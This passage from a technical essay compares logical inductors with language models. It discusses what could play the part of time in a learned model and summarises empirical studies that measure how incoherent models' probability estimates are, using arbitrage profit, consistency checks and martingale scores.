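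Another reply is that nobody has to use a logical inductor with ruined prices. The constructed algorithm guarantees more than the criterion requires, as the cap shows. This seems to me the better defence, but it defends the algorithm rather than the criterion. The theorems about coherence and timely learning follow from the criterion alone, so they also hold for the ruined markets. Any advantage the algorithm has over those markets must come from its other properties, and the one we have, the cap, depends heavily on the order of the list of traders. Whoever writes the list can give a chosen trader a cap of $12 by putting it in position 1, but this doubles the cap of every trader that moves down a place to make room.

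Defenders can also say that rates of learning are a separate subject, which researchers can study once they have a sound idea of what is being learned. The cap partly supports this, because it is easy to improve. The firm weights its traders by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the proof needs only weights that add up to no more than 1. If the kth trader had a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) instead, the cap would be 3 · k(k+1) · 2ᵇ. For the trader in position 100 with a budget of one dollar, the cap would fall from about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars to $60,600.

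Such improvements are limited. With a budget of one dollar, this argument gives each trader a cap of $6 divided by its weight. Since the weights cannot sum to more than 1, fewer than 100 traders can have caps below $600, however we choose the weights. A bound in days would also need an assumption about how soon proofs arrive, because the criterion allows the deductive process to be arbitrarily slow.

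## What could play the part of time in a learned model

We can put up with contradictions in a logical inductor's prices partly because each of them goes away in time. It is tempting to excuse a language model's contradictions on the same grounds, with an argument like this:

1. A reasoner with limited computing power must be incoherent somewhere.
2. Logical inductors show that such a reasoner can, given enough time, correct any pattern of incoherence that an efficient trader could keep profiting from.
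3. Learned models are under similar pressure to correct their errors.
4. We can therefore tolerate the incoherence of today's models as temporary.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't make this argument. They have a more modest hope for practical systems, which will rely on shortcuts. They expect these systems to be easier to make reliable if scientists can relate the shortcuts to an algorithm that provably behaves well. For a language model, that would mean finding something that corresponds to the market's days and checking whether the model corrects errors from earlier days on later ones.

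### What limited computing power excuses

The argument starts from the theorem that no computable probabilities are coherent over arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, makes a similar point about bounded reasoning in general.

But the theorem is no excuse for any particular contradiction. If a model gives a claim 70% in one session and its negation 50% in another, adding the two numbers is enough to find the error. An error is just as easy to spot if the model rates a bill more likely to pass by June than by December. Contradictions are harder to find among many connected claims, because checking n claims may mean searching through 2ⁿ worlds.

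Finding the right pair of claims to compare can also be hard. A system that has given a million answers has about 500 billion pairs to check, so limited resources are a fair excuse for missing some inconsistencies, though a poor one when both questions appear on the same page. How much incoherence we should forgive depends on how much computation it would take to detect, which is also why logical induction limits traders to polynomial time.

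The claim about logical inductors is also correct, but "enough time" has no upper limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. So even if learned models were under the same pressure toward coherence as a logical inductor, we could not tell whether a contradiction would last a month or a thousand years.

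### What feedback adds

A logical inductor corrects its prices because past prices and losses carry over from day to day, each day allows more computation, the deductive process supplies proven sentences, and traders lose influence when they lose money. Traders can exploit some contradictions, such as a gap between the prices of a sentence and its double negation, without any input from the deductive process. They can profit from others, such as bad prices for the three possible outputs of a program, only after the process has listed the relevant facts, however long that takes.

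Prices can also be biased without contradicting each other, and correcting a bias requires faster feedback. Suppose a market prices a long series of claims at 80 cents each, but only 70% of them are true. A trader sells one share of each. While 1,000 of these bets are open, there may be a plausible world in which every claim is true and the trader loses $200. Once the bets settle, the trader loses 20 cents on each of 700 claims and gains 80 cents on each of the other 300, for a profit of $100. But if new claims arrive much faster than old ones settle, the possible loss keeps growing, and the trader doesn't exploit the market. A trader that learns each result before placing the next bet can stake a small fraction of its money each time, and its winnings will grow without limit.

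Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which they call affine unbiasedness from feedback. Let A₁, A₂, … be bounded combinations of sentences, as in the theorem on affine coherence, and suppose that each Aₙ has the same value vₙ in every consistent world. Choose an easily computed series of days, spaced so that a program can work out the value for one chosen day in a number of steps proportional to the number of the next chosen day. Then pick weights w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1 that are zero on all the other days and have an infinite sum. The theorem states that

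[w₁·(P₁(A₁) − v₁) + … + wₙ·(Pₙ(Aₙ) − vₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ) tends to 0.

The market's average bias on the chosen days disappears. The weights may vary continuously with the prices, so they can pick out, for example, the chosen days when the price is near 80 cents. If these weights have an infinite sum, about 80% of the claims on those days will turn out to be true.

The theorem guarantees nothing about the days between the chosen ones, and these gaps can grow quickly. If a program takes 2ⁿ steps on input n, the chosen days are soon as far apart as the purchases of the earlier trader that waited for each proof before buying again. But a fixed delay does no harm in the long run. If every answer arrives 1,000 days after its question, we can split the questions into 1,000 series by taking every thousandth one. Within each series, every answer arrives by the time the next question is asked, so the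 theorem applies to all the series and the overall average bias disappears too.

### When better prediction creates a contradiction

Training a language model to predict text lowers its negative log-likelihood, a measure of error that is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that came next. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proved that this kind of training can produce contradictions. The paper is a single-author preprint without external peer review, but the proof is short enough to check by hand.

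Suppose half the texts in a corpus are by an author who always asserts a claim φ, and half are by an author who always denies it. The first author writes in a formal style 60% of the time, and the second does so 40% of the time. Each author is perfectly consistent. Every 1,000 texts then include:

| Style | Texts asserting φ | Texts denying φ |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 300 | 200 |
| Informal | 200 | 300 |

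A model that fits this corpus perfectly gives φ a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in an informal one. In general, the two probabilities are (1+ρ)/2 and (1−ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between author and style, here 0.2.

A bettor can sell a share of φ for 60 cents in the formal context and buy one for 40 cents in the informal context. The two shares cancel out whether φ is true or false, so the bettor keeps 20 cents. The arbitrage profit per unit staked, with half a share on each side, is 0.1.

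More data doesn't help, because a million texts from these authors have the same proportions as a thousand. A bigger model doesn't help either, since the result already assumes a perfect fit. Training would move a coherent model away from coherence. A model that gave φ a probability of 0.5 in both styles would average 1 bit of error per text, while the incoherent answers of 0.6 and 0.4 reduce this to about 0.971 bits.

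The model is coherent within each style, since it gives φ and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The contradiction appears only when we compare the two styles, and training by prediction never involves that comparison.

An obvious objection is that context is evidence. In this corpus, a formal style makes it more likely that the author asserts φ, and it is rational to change a probability in response to evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that when people use the model to answer questions, they choose the style freely, and their choice has no bearing on whether φ is true. The model therefore has to assign a single probability only across wordings that whoever deploys it has declared equivalent. On this view, the model applies Bayes' theorem correctly, and the "defect" is a mismatch between imitating a corpus and answering questions.

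I think the reply succeeds for questions such as which of two mountains is higher. It is weaker when the wording is evidence about the asker's situation, since two questions that look equivalent may then deserve different answers. The objection also shows a difference from logical induction, which assigns each sentence one probability a day, without any context. A logical inductor could assign separate probabilities to "φ is true" and "the author of this formal text asserts φ". The model in the theorem gives the probability of the second, and the contradiction arises when we read it as the probability of the first.

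The theorem covers an idealised corpus and training by prediction alone. Developers usually train a model further, for example by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good. Rewarding true answers in both styles would bring the two probabilities together wherever someone knows the truth. Dragonevskiy proposes penalising the gap between styles, which would bring them together even where nobody knows the truth. Developers would have to add either method deliberately, since neither follows from better prediction of the corpus.

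### Four candidates for "day n"

Whether a learned model is under the right kind of pressure also depends on what counts as a day. The table compares four candidates with a released model that has fixed weights (the numbers training adjusts) and no memory between sessions.

| What counts as time | Beliefs persist | Computing power per question grows | Verified answers arrive | Errors carry a penalty |
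|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Yes, in the weights | No | For some tasks | Yes, for wrong predictions |
| Model generations | Only indirectly | Usually | Yes | Through developers' choices |
| Reasoning tokens | Until the session ends | Yes | Only from outside tools | No |
| Questions put to a system with lasting memory | Yes | If its designers allow it | If someone records outcomes | If the system revises its methods |
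| Sessions with a released model | Fixed weights only | No | No | No |

Training steps seem the most natural candidate for time, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced and changes them in response to errors. But later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, and most of the text it learns from isn't guaranteed to be true. Mathematics and programming problems are an exception when a computer can check the answers. The two-author example also shows that penalizing wrong predictions doesn't necessarily penalize contradictions.

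Computing power is also a problem. Running n training steps on a network of fixed size takes time roughly proportional to n. If the training data is easy to generate, a polynomial-time trader could repeat the training run and work out the model's answers in advance. As we saw, a market that such a trader can compute is not a logical inductor over arithmetic. Restricting the traders to faster programs might avoid this, but training still ends, and once the weights are fixed there are no more training steps to play the part of time.

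Successive generations of models do better on computing power. If each generation used ten times as much computation as the one before, the amount would eventually outgrow any polynomial in the number of generations. But developers often train a new model from fresh weights. The new model may pick up beliefs from its training text, which can include its predecessors' answers, but it has no direct record of the probabilities they gave or of which methods failed. Developers carry lessons forward by testing each model and changing how they train the next, so a contradiction that no one tests for may survive. There are also very few generations, and a guarantee that holds only after some unknown day N may not apply to the fifth or the tenth.

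Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes while working on a question before it answers. They come closest to Critch's example of someone who thinks about a digit for a minute and then for a day. The model can use what it has already written, and each further token adds computation. But unless it can run a program or consult a proof checker, it can check its work only against its own conclusions. It also isn't penalized for a mistaken step as it reasons, though earlier training may have rewarded careful reasoning. The theorems also guarantee little about a single question. They show only that a logical inductor's price will settle in the limit, since the results about timely learning apply to long series of questions. A model that reasons well about June in one session and about December in another can still give contradictory answers.

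A system with lasting memory could come much closer to a market. Suppose it records every probability it gives, looks up related answers before giving a new one, and later records what happened. It could then detect that its forecasts for December are lower than those for June, or that only half the claims it rated at 80% came true. To correct these errors, it would also have to rely less on the methods that produced them, as the trading firm does when a trader runs out of budget. Slow feedback would delay these corrections. If the system answers 1,000 questions a day and each takes a year to settle, it will make 365,000 forecasts before the first result arrives.

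A released model with fixed weights and separate sessions has almost nothing that could play the part of time. Suppose that in every session it assigns a bill a 40% chance of passing by June and a 35% chance of passing by December. A bettor who sells the June ticket and buys the December ticket at those prices gains at least 5 cents each time. After 1,000 such pairs of bets, the bettor is at least $50 ahead and the model has not changed. It behaves like the market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and its losses are finite only because its developers will eventually withdraw it.

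The argument for tolerance therefore fails for a model of this kind. It is more plausible for a system that is still learning from checked answers and has a way to detect its own contradictions. Whether contradictions shrink as models grow or reason for longer has to be measured.

### Learning only from one's own choices

The deductive process lists theorems whatever the market's prices are, so a logical inductor's mistakes don't stop it from receiving the theorems that could correct them. A system that acts on its beliefs may not have this protection. A navigation program that sends a driver over a bridge can record how long the bridge took, but not how long the tunnel would have taken. If it overestimates the tunnel time, it may never send anyone through the tunnel, and so never get the data to correct its estimate.

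Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a standard for learners in this position. In each round, an agent chooses one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what the other options would have paid. The agent's competitors are hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward in each round. Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of the agent:

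- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. At the times when the agent rejects it, the total by which the rewards in those tests have fallen short of the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose an agent chooses each round between 60 cents for certain and a ticket that pays a dollar if some distant binary digit of pi is 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, but this agent can't. Another hypothesis always recommends taking the 60 cents and predicts a payoff of exactly that. Its prediction is always right, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and from some round on the agent must estimate its own payoff at 60 cents or more. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 60 cents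 on average. If it has no way to predict the digits, the tickets pay only about 50 cents on average, so it has to take the certain money almost every time.

If the certain payment is only 40 cents, a hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents will do better than it promises whenever the agent tests it. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to at least 49 cents, which it can earn only by buying tickets.

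The algorithm that meets this standard holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) in round n for the hypothesis in position i on the list. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time. If the first hypothesis has lost everything by round 1,000, it will have received another unit by about round 2,718 and can bid again.

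In the logical induction algorithm, a copy of a trader that has used up its budget never trades again. An agent that learns only from its own choices shouldn't dismiss a hypothesis permanently, because its few tests may have come at unlucky moments. It has to keep experimenting forever, though less and less often.

This standard also takes much less computation to meet. The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. Nobody has to give the agent a list of theorems, because the rewards provide the feedback.

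The guarantees are weaker in return. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can always identify an option that pays at least some known amount, the agent will earn at least that amount on average in the limit. They interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money, including Dutch books. But the guarantee covers only the average, so the total loss can still grow without limit. An agent could be 1,000 units short after a million rounds and 10,000 short after a hundred million and still meet the guarantee, as long as its average shortfall keeps shrinking to zero. Like logical induction, the theory sets no deadline for the agent to behave well. An agent betting on the digits of pi must eventually learn to treat them as even bets, but it doesn't have to treat them that way at first.

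An agent that used a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected reward would still need to experiment. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this approach has trouble with claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Choosing at random some of the time would help, but they don't think rationality should require it.

They also leave open whether their standard can be strengthened to imply the coherence properties of logical inductors. The current standard only requires the agent to estimate the reward of the option it takes. A system with lasting memory could therefore meet the standard, learn to make good choices, and still give contradictory probabilities for claims that never affect its rewards.

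## Measured incoherence in language models, and whether it shrinks

No theorem guarantees that a language model's contradictions will shrink, so researchers have to measure them. They usually ask a model for the probabilities of several related claims, each in a separate session, and check whether a single probability distribution could have produced all the answers. The results vary widely between models and, for a single model, between wordings of the same question.

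### Arbitrage profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. Suppose the model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n events. We list every outcome that the events can tell apart, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys bᵢ one-dollar tickets on event i, where a negative number means a sale. In outcome j the bettor gains

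b₁·(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂·(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ·(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The arbitrage profit is the largest t for which some set of bets gains at least t in every outcome, subject to

|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Without this limit on the total stake, a bettor could double any sure profit by doubling every bet. If we count purchases and sales separately, the gains and the limit are linear in the bets. Finding the best bets is therefore a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.

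In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock's next daily return being between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to its being between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to its being between −1 and 1. (The unit is the standard deviation of the stock's recent returns.) The probabilities of the two parts add up to 0.7833, which is less than the 0.8167 given to the whole. Suppose a bettor can trade tickets at these probabilities, each paying $1 if the return falls in its range. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part for 26.11 cents in total and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 27.22 cents. If the return is between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 1.11 cents either way, so the arbitrage profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

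The same number measures how far the model's answers are from being coherent. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes them coherent, giving 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. Smaller changes would not be enough, because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334. In general, the arbitrage profit is the smallest amount such that changing each stated probability by at most that amount can make the list coherent.

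It is easy to see why the profit cannot be more than this. Any coherent list q₁, …, qₙ comes from some weighting of the outcomes. The bettor's worst gain is at most the weighted average gain, which is

b₁·(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ·(qₙ − pₙ).

Since the stakes total at most 1, this sum is no greater than the largest gap between a q and its p. The other half of the proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some set of bets earns the whole gap.

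The traveller who gave probabilities of 0.7 to rain, 0.6 to a late train and 0.2 to both lost ten cents in total on three tickets, which is an arbitrage profit of about 0.033 per ticket. The nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233.

Arbitrage profit depends on which questions a researcher asks. Adding a question can raise it but never lower it, so two models are comparable only on the same questions. Arbitrage profit also doesn't measure accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. Because the profit doesn't depend on what happens, researchers can compute it without waiting for the outcomes.

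The measure puts no limit on the bettor's computing power and covers a single set of prices, so it is closer to the classical ban on Dutch books than to the logical induction criterion. The linear programme has one inequality for each outcome, so researchers use small families of events to keep the number of outcomes manageable.

### Checking one rule at a time

Earlier studies tested selected rules of probability. In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths reported that language models' probability judgments violate several identities of probability theory in ways that resemble human errors. In a study published the same year, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent answers to one-sentence forecasting questions, even when the check only compared a claim with its negation.

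Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this work to ten rules. One requires a claim and its negation to add up to 1, another requires two wordings of a claim to get the same probability, and another requires P(A) to be no higher than P(B) when A implies B. The more complicated rules involve conditional probabilities, such as

P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B).

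Their measure also uses a bettor's guaranteed profit, but the bettor trades with a market maker whose price moves with each purchase. As a result, an error of the same size yields more profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the profit is about 0.01. If it gives 0.89 and 0.01, the profit is about 0.057, though both totals miss 1 by 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit is 0.05 in both cases.

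Paleka and colleagues counted a violation whenever their measure reached 0.01. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini violated the negation rule in 58% of cases, the rule for rewordings in 56% and the rule for implications in 27%. The rate for implications is lower partly because an inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation. If A implies B, a model that gives 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B satisfies the rule even if both probabilities are badly wrong.

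These checks test rules separately, so they can miss contradictions that appear only when several answers are combined. The main advantage of arbitrage profit is that it takes into account everything that follows from the full list of answers.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast the next day's return on individual stocks. They drew 50 trading days between mid-August and late December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. In the basic test, a model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and the boundaries of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. Each question went to a fresh session with no access to the other answers. Including follow-up experiments, the study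 collected 365,100 answers.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding doesn't explain these small contradictions, because the models had to answer to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199. Making its 14 answers coherent would, on average, require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

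Logical links between questions made the problem worse. In one follow-up, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and added 16 questions about both together, such as the probability that stock A's return falls in the lowest range and stock B's in the highest. The mean profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's entire profit in the basic test.

Extra questions can only raise the measure, so a second comparison used eight questions in every set. Four questions in each set asked where stock A would land. In the linked sets, the other four divided one of those events according to where stock B would land, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that event. In the dispersed sets, the other four also asked about both stocks but came from different events, so their probabilities had no such total to match. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked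 sets. When the questions linked two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021. A bettor who looked only at questions about one stock on one day would miss this extra profit.

The study also included forecasts of returns several years away, which nobody can yet check. Mean profits were 0.0080 for a trading day two years ahead, 0.0070 for five years and 0.0077 for ten. These are three to four times the profit on the next day's return, although the possible ranges and the logic connecting them are the same.

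### Wording and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar then added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, saying, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Notes expressing optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had the largest effect, increasing incoherence about tenfold.

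A small pull towards the number in such a note would be enough to explain an effect of this size. Suppose a model starts with coherent answers and moves each one a tenth of the way towards 70%. The probabilities of the four ranges then add up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A bettor can sell one ticket on each range for a total of $1.18 and pay out $1, making a profit of $0.045 per ticket, more than 20 times the profit for GPT-OSS-120B in the basic test. The gut feeling might be weak evidence about one event, but it can't be evidence that all four ranges are more likely.

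Relevant information sometimes lowered the profit and sometimes raised it. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it, but telling the model to count those frequencies and then adjust them by judgment raised it considerably. Naming the company raised it a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A model that uses the headline differently in each session may improve some of its forecasts while making them disagree with each other.

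Very little of this incoherence came from randomness in the answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging repeated answers removed only a modest part of it.

The method for extracting a probability matters too. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, a hypothesis may follow from a premise, contradict it or do neither. For each label they asked whether it was the right one and, separately, whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The two answers should add up to 1, and the average amount by which they missed was:

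| System and method | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability written out in its answer | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" as its next word | 0.293 |

The arbitrage profit on a single pair is half the amount by which its two probabilities miss a sum of 1. Qwen's two sets of answers also erred in opposite directions, with the written probabilities for a pair adding up to about 1.05 on average and the next-word probabilities to about 0.74. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the next-word method gave both a statement and its negation less than 50%. Measured incoherence therefore depends on how the probabilities are obtained as well as on the model.

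Some of Jev's remaining errors depended on the form of the question. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities for an item added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1. The excess is small for each label, but a bettor who sold Jev a ticket on each one at those prices, with the winning ticket paying $1, would make an average profit of 14 cents per item.

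### Do more capable models contradict themselves less?

Across the 15 models in the stock market study, the more coherent models tended to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar measured forecasting error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and the Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, while the arbitrage profit from the most incoherent model was nearly a hundred times that from the most coherent.

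In the study by Paleka and colleagues, the link between coherence and accuracy depended on the rule. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 for violations of the conditional probability rule and 0.60 for violations of the negation rule. On questions the researchers generated from news articles, the correlations were 0.71 and −0.36. The negative correlation means that forecasters who broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate, possibly because a forecaster can pass this test by answering 50% to every question.

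Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. In one item, several sources have reported on whether an invented textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be either careful or careless. The law requires

P(closes) = P(careful) · P(closes if careful) + P(careless) · P(closes if careless).

The models had to infer the newspaper's reliability from records in the prompt. The correct values give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for the probability on the left and each of those on the right in separate calls, then compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. The gap is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). If a model answered 0.35 directly and its parts implied 0.307, the gap would be about 0.2. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts:

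| Model | Mean gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The first two models' direct answers differed from their parts by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 had about three times the mean gap of Claude Opus 5.5, a larger and more expensive model from the same developer. Many of the other differences between models are too uncertain to support a ranking.

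To estimate the persistent gap, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and separated the part of the gap that changed with the wording from the part that didn't. (The two columns average over different questions and weight large gaps differently, so the persistent gap can be larger than the mean.) GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore help with GLM's contradictions much more than with Gemini's. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only 83 comparisons per model, but there is clear evidence of some persistent gap for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

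The gap depended on the difficulty of the items as well as on the model. On the simplest items, which stated every number, the mean gap was at most 0.055 for every model. It rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku on items that combined several linked claims and described the sources' reliability only in words. A model can therefore do the arithmetic correctly when it is given the numbers and still be incoherent when it has to estimate them itself.

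Potash also found that each model's answers were less accurate where its gaps were larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because if the direct answer and the parts disagree by a lot, at least one of them must be far from the truth.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared stated probabilities with decisions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different prompts. Some of these described the same choice in three ways:

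- Act if the probability is above one third.
- Act given that missing a true case costs twice as much as a false alarm.
- Take a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't.

At probability q, the bet gains 2q − (1 − q) points on average, which is positive when q is above one third. The second version has the same threshold, so someone who maximises expected value would make the same choice in all three. The less capable models chose differently across the versions, and often required a higher probability to take the bet. Smolin and Wilder found that such framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

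They also tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to prompts they had held back. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Predictability is a weaker property than coherence. If a model added 0.1 to a coherent probability in every answer, its answers would be easy to predict from one number, but its probabilities for a claim and its negation would always add up to 1.2.

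Together, these studies suggest that stronger models tend to be more coherent. A clear exception is GPT-OSS-120B, which had a lower arbitrage profit in the stock market study than much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for their follow-up experiments partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials on other data, and they have not shown that the models would rank the same way with other prompts.

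### Does longer reasoning help?

The models that reasoned longest in Potash's study were not the most coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Potash also ran most of them at medium reasoning effort but Grok at low and DeepSeek and GLM at high, and each company defines "medium" for itself.

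Comparing a model with itself avoids some of these difficulties. Hard questions can lead to both longer reasoning and larger gaps, so Potash compared the three wordings of the same question. Across these wordings, the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the gap was between −0.08 and 0.13 for all seven models, and none was clearly different from zero. This result covers only the natural variation in how long a model reasons, so a much larger deliberate increase could still have an effect.

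In one of its mistakes, DeepSeek V4-Pro got every part of a calculation right but gave a final answer that contradicted them. The question described 300 batteries from two production lines, where technicians had mostly used slow charging on the older line. It asked how likely a randomly chosen battery, from either line, would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly. DeepSeek gave the correct share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for slow charging on each, which together imply 0.605. Its direct answer was 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that had actually been charged slowly.

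Reasoning can also be incoherent over time. Suppose a forecaster can predict that another hour of thought will make them more confident in a claim. They should then be more confident already. For a reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem, the expected change in belief is zero whatever the current belief:

E[later belief − current belief | current belief = p] = 0 for every p.

This is called the martingale property. Beliefs can change, but nobody can tell from the current belief which way they will move. As we saw, a trader can exploit a market whose prices keep moving predictably from one day to the next.

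He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models have this property as they reason. A second model, GPT-4o, read each stage of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ · starting belief,

and used the slope β₁ as the score. A Bayesian reasoner should have a slope of zero. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.05 further upwards than one that starts at 0.3.

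The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions in which a model reasoned alone, so high starting beliefs tended to rise relative to low ones. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.103 for disputed questions of value. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Asking for critical thinking made almost no difference. The average slope over all subjects was 0.072 with that request and 0.075 with no special instructions.

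He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment. The forecasting results count against a more innocent explanation for a positive slope, that the first answers were too cautious and further reasoning rightly made them firmer. The set-ups whose slopes were further from zero also made less accurate forecasts. Random mistakes by the rating model don't explain the pattern either, because they would push the slope below zero. If the model rated a starting belief too high by chance, the belief would seem to fall afterwards.

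The pattern did not appear when two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, as none of the slopes differed significantly from zero. But this test was not very sensitive, since even a slope of −0.093 was not significant. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, are also well behind current ones. DeepSeek R1 was trained to reason at length, but He and colleagues say they have not studied the effect of such training systematically.

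Reasoning changes what a model answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning they followed. Two sessions that start from the same question can therefore reach different probabilities because their reasoning happened to differ. Longer reasoning gives each session more opportunity to revise its answer, but no way to make it consistent with another session's answer.

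Asking a model related questions together can make its answers much more coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent. The benefit seems to come from seeing the right questions together. Jev did not show this benefit. Its average miss on negation pairs was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent its ten questions about an item together or separately. Jev's design is not public, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

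A system could generate the related questions itself. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that did this with GPT-4o-mini. Before answering, it asked the model a related question, such as the negation of the original, and adjusted the two answers to make them consistent. Repeating this up to four times made the forecaster more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or the accuracy of its forecasts.

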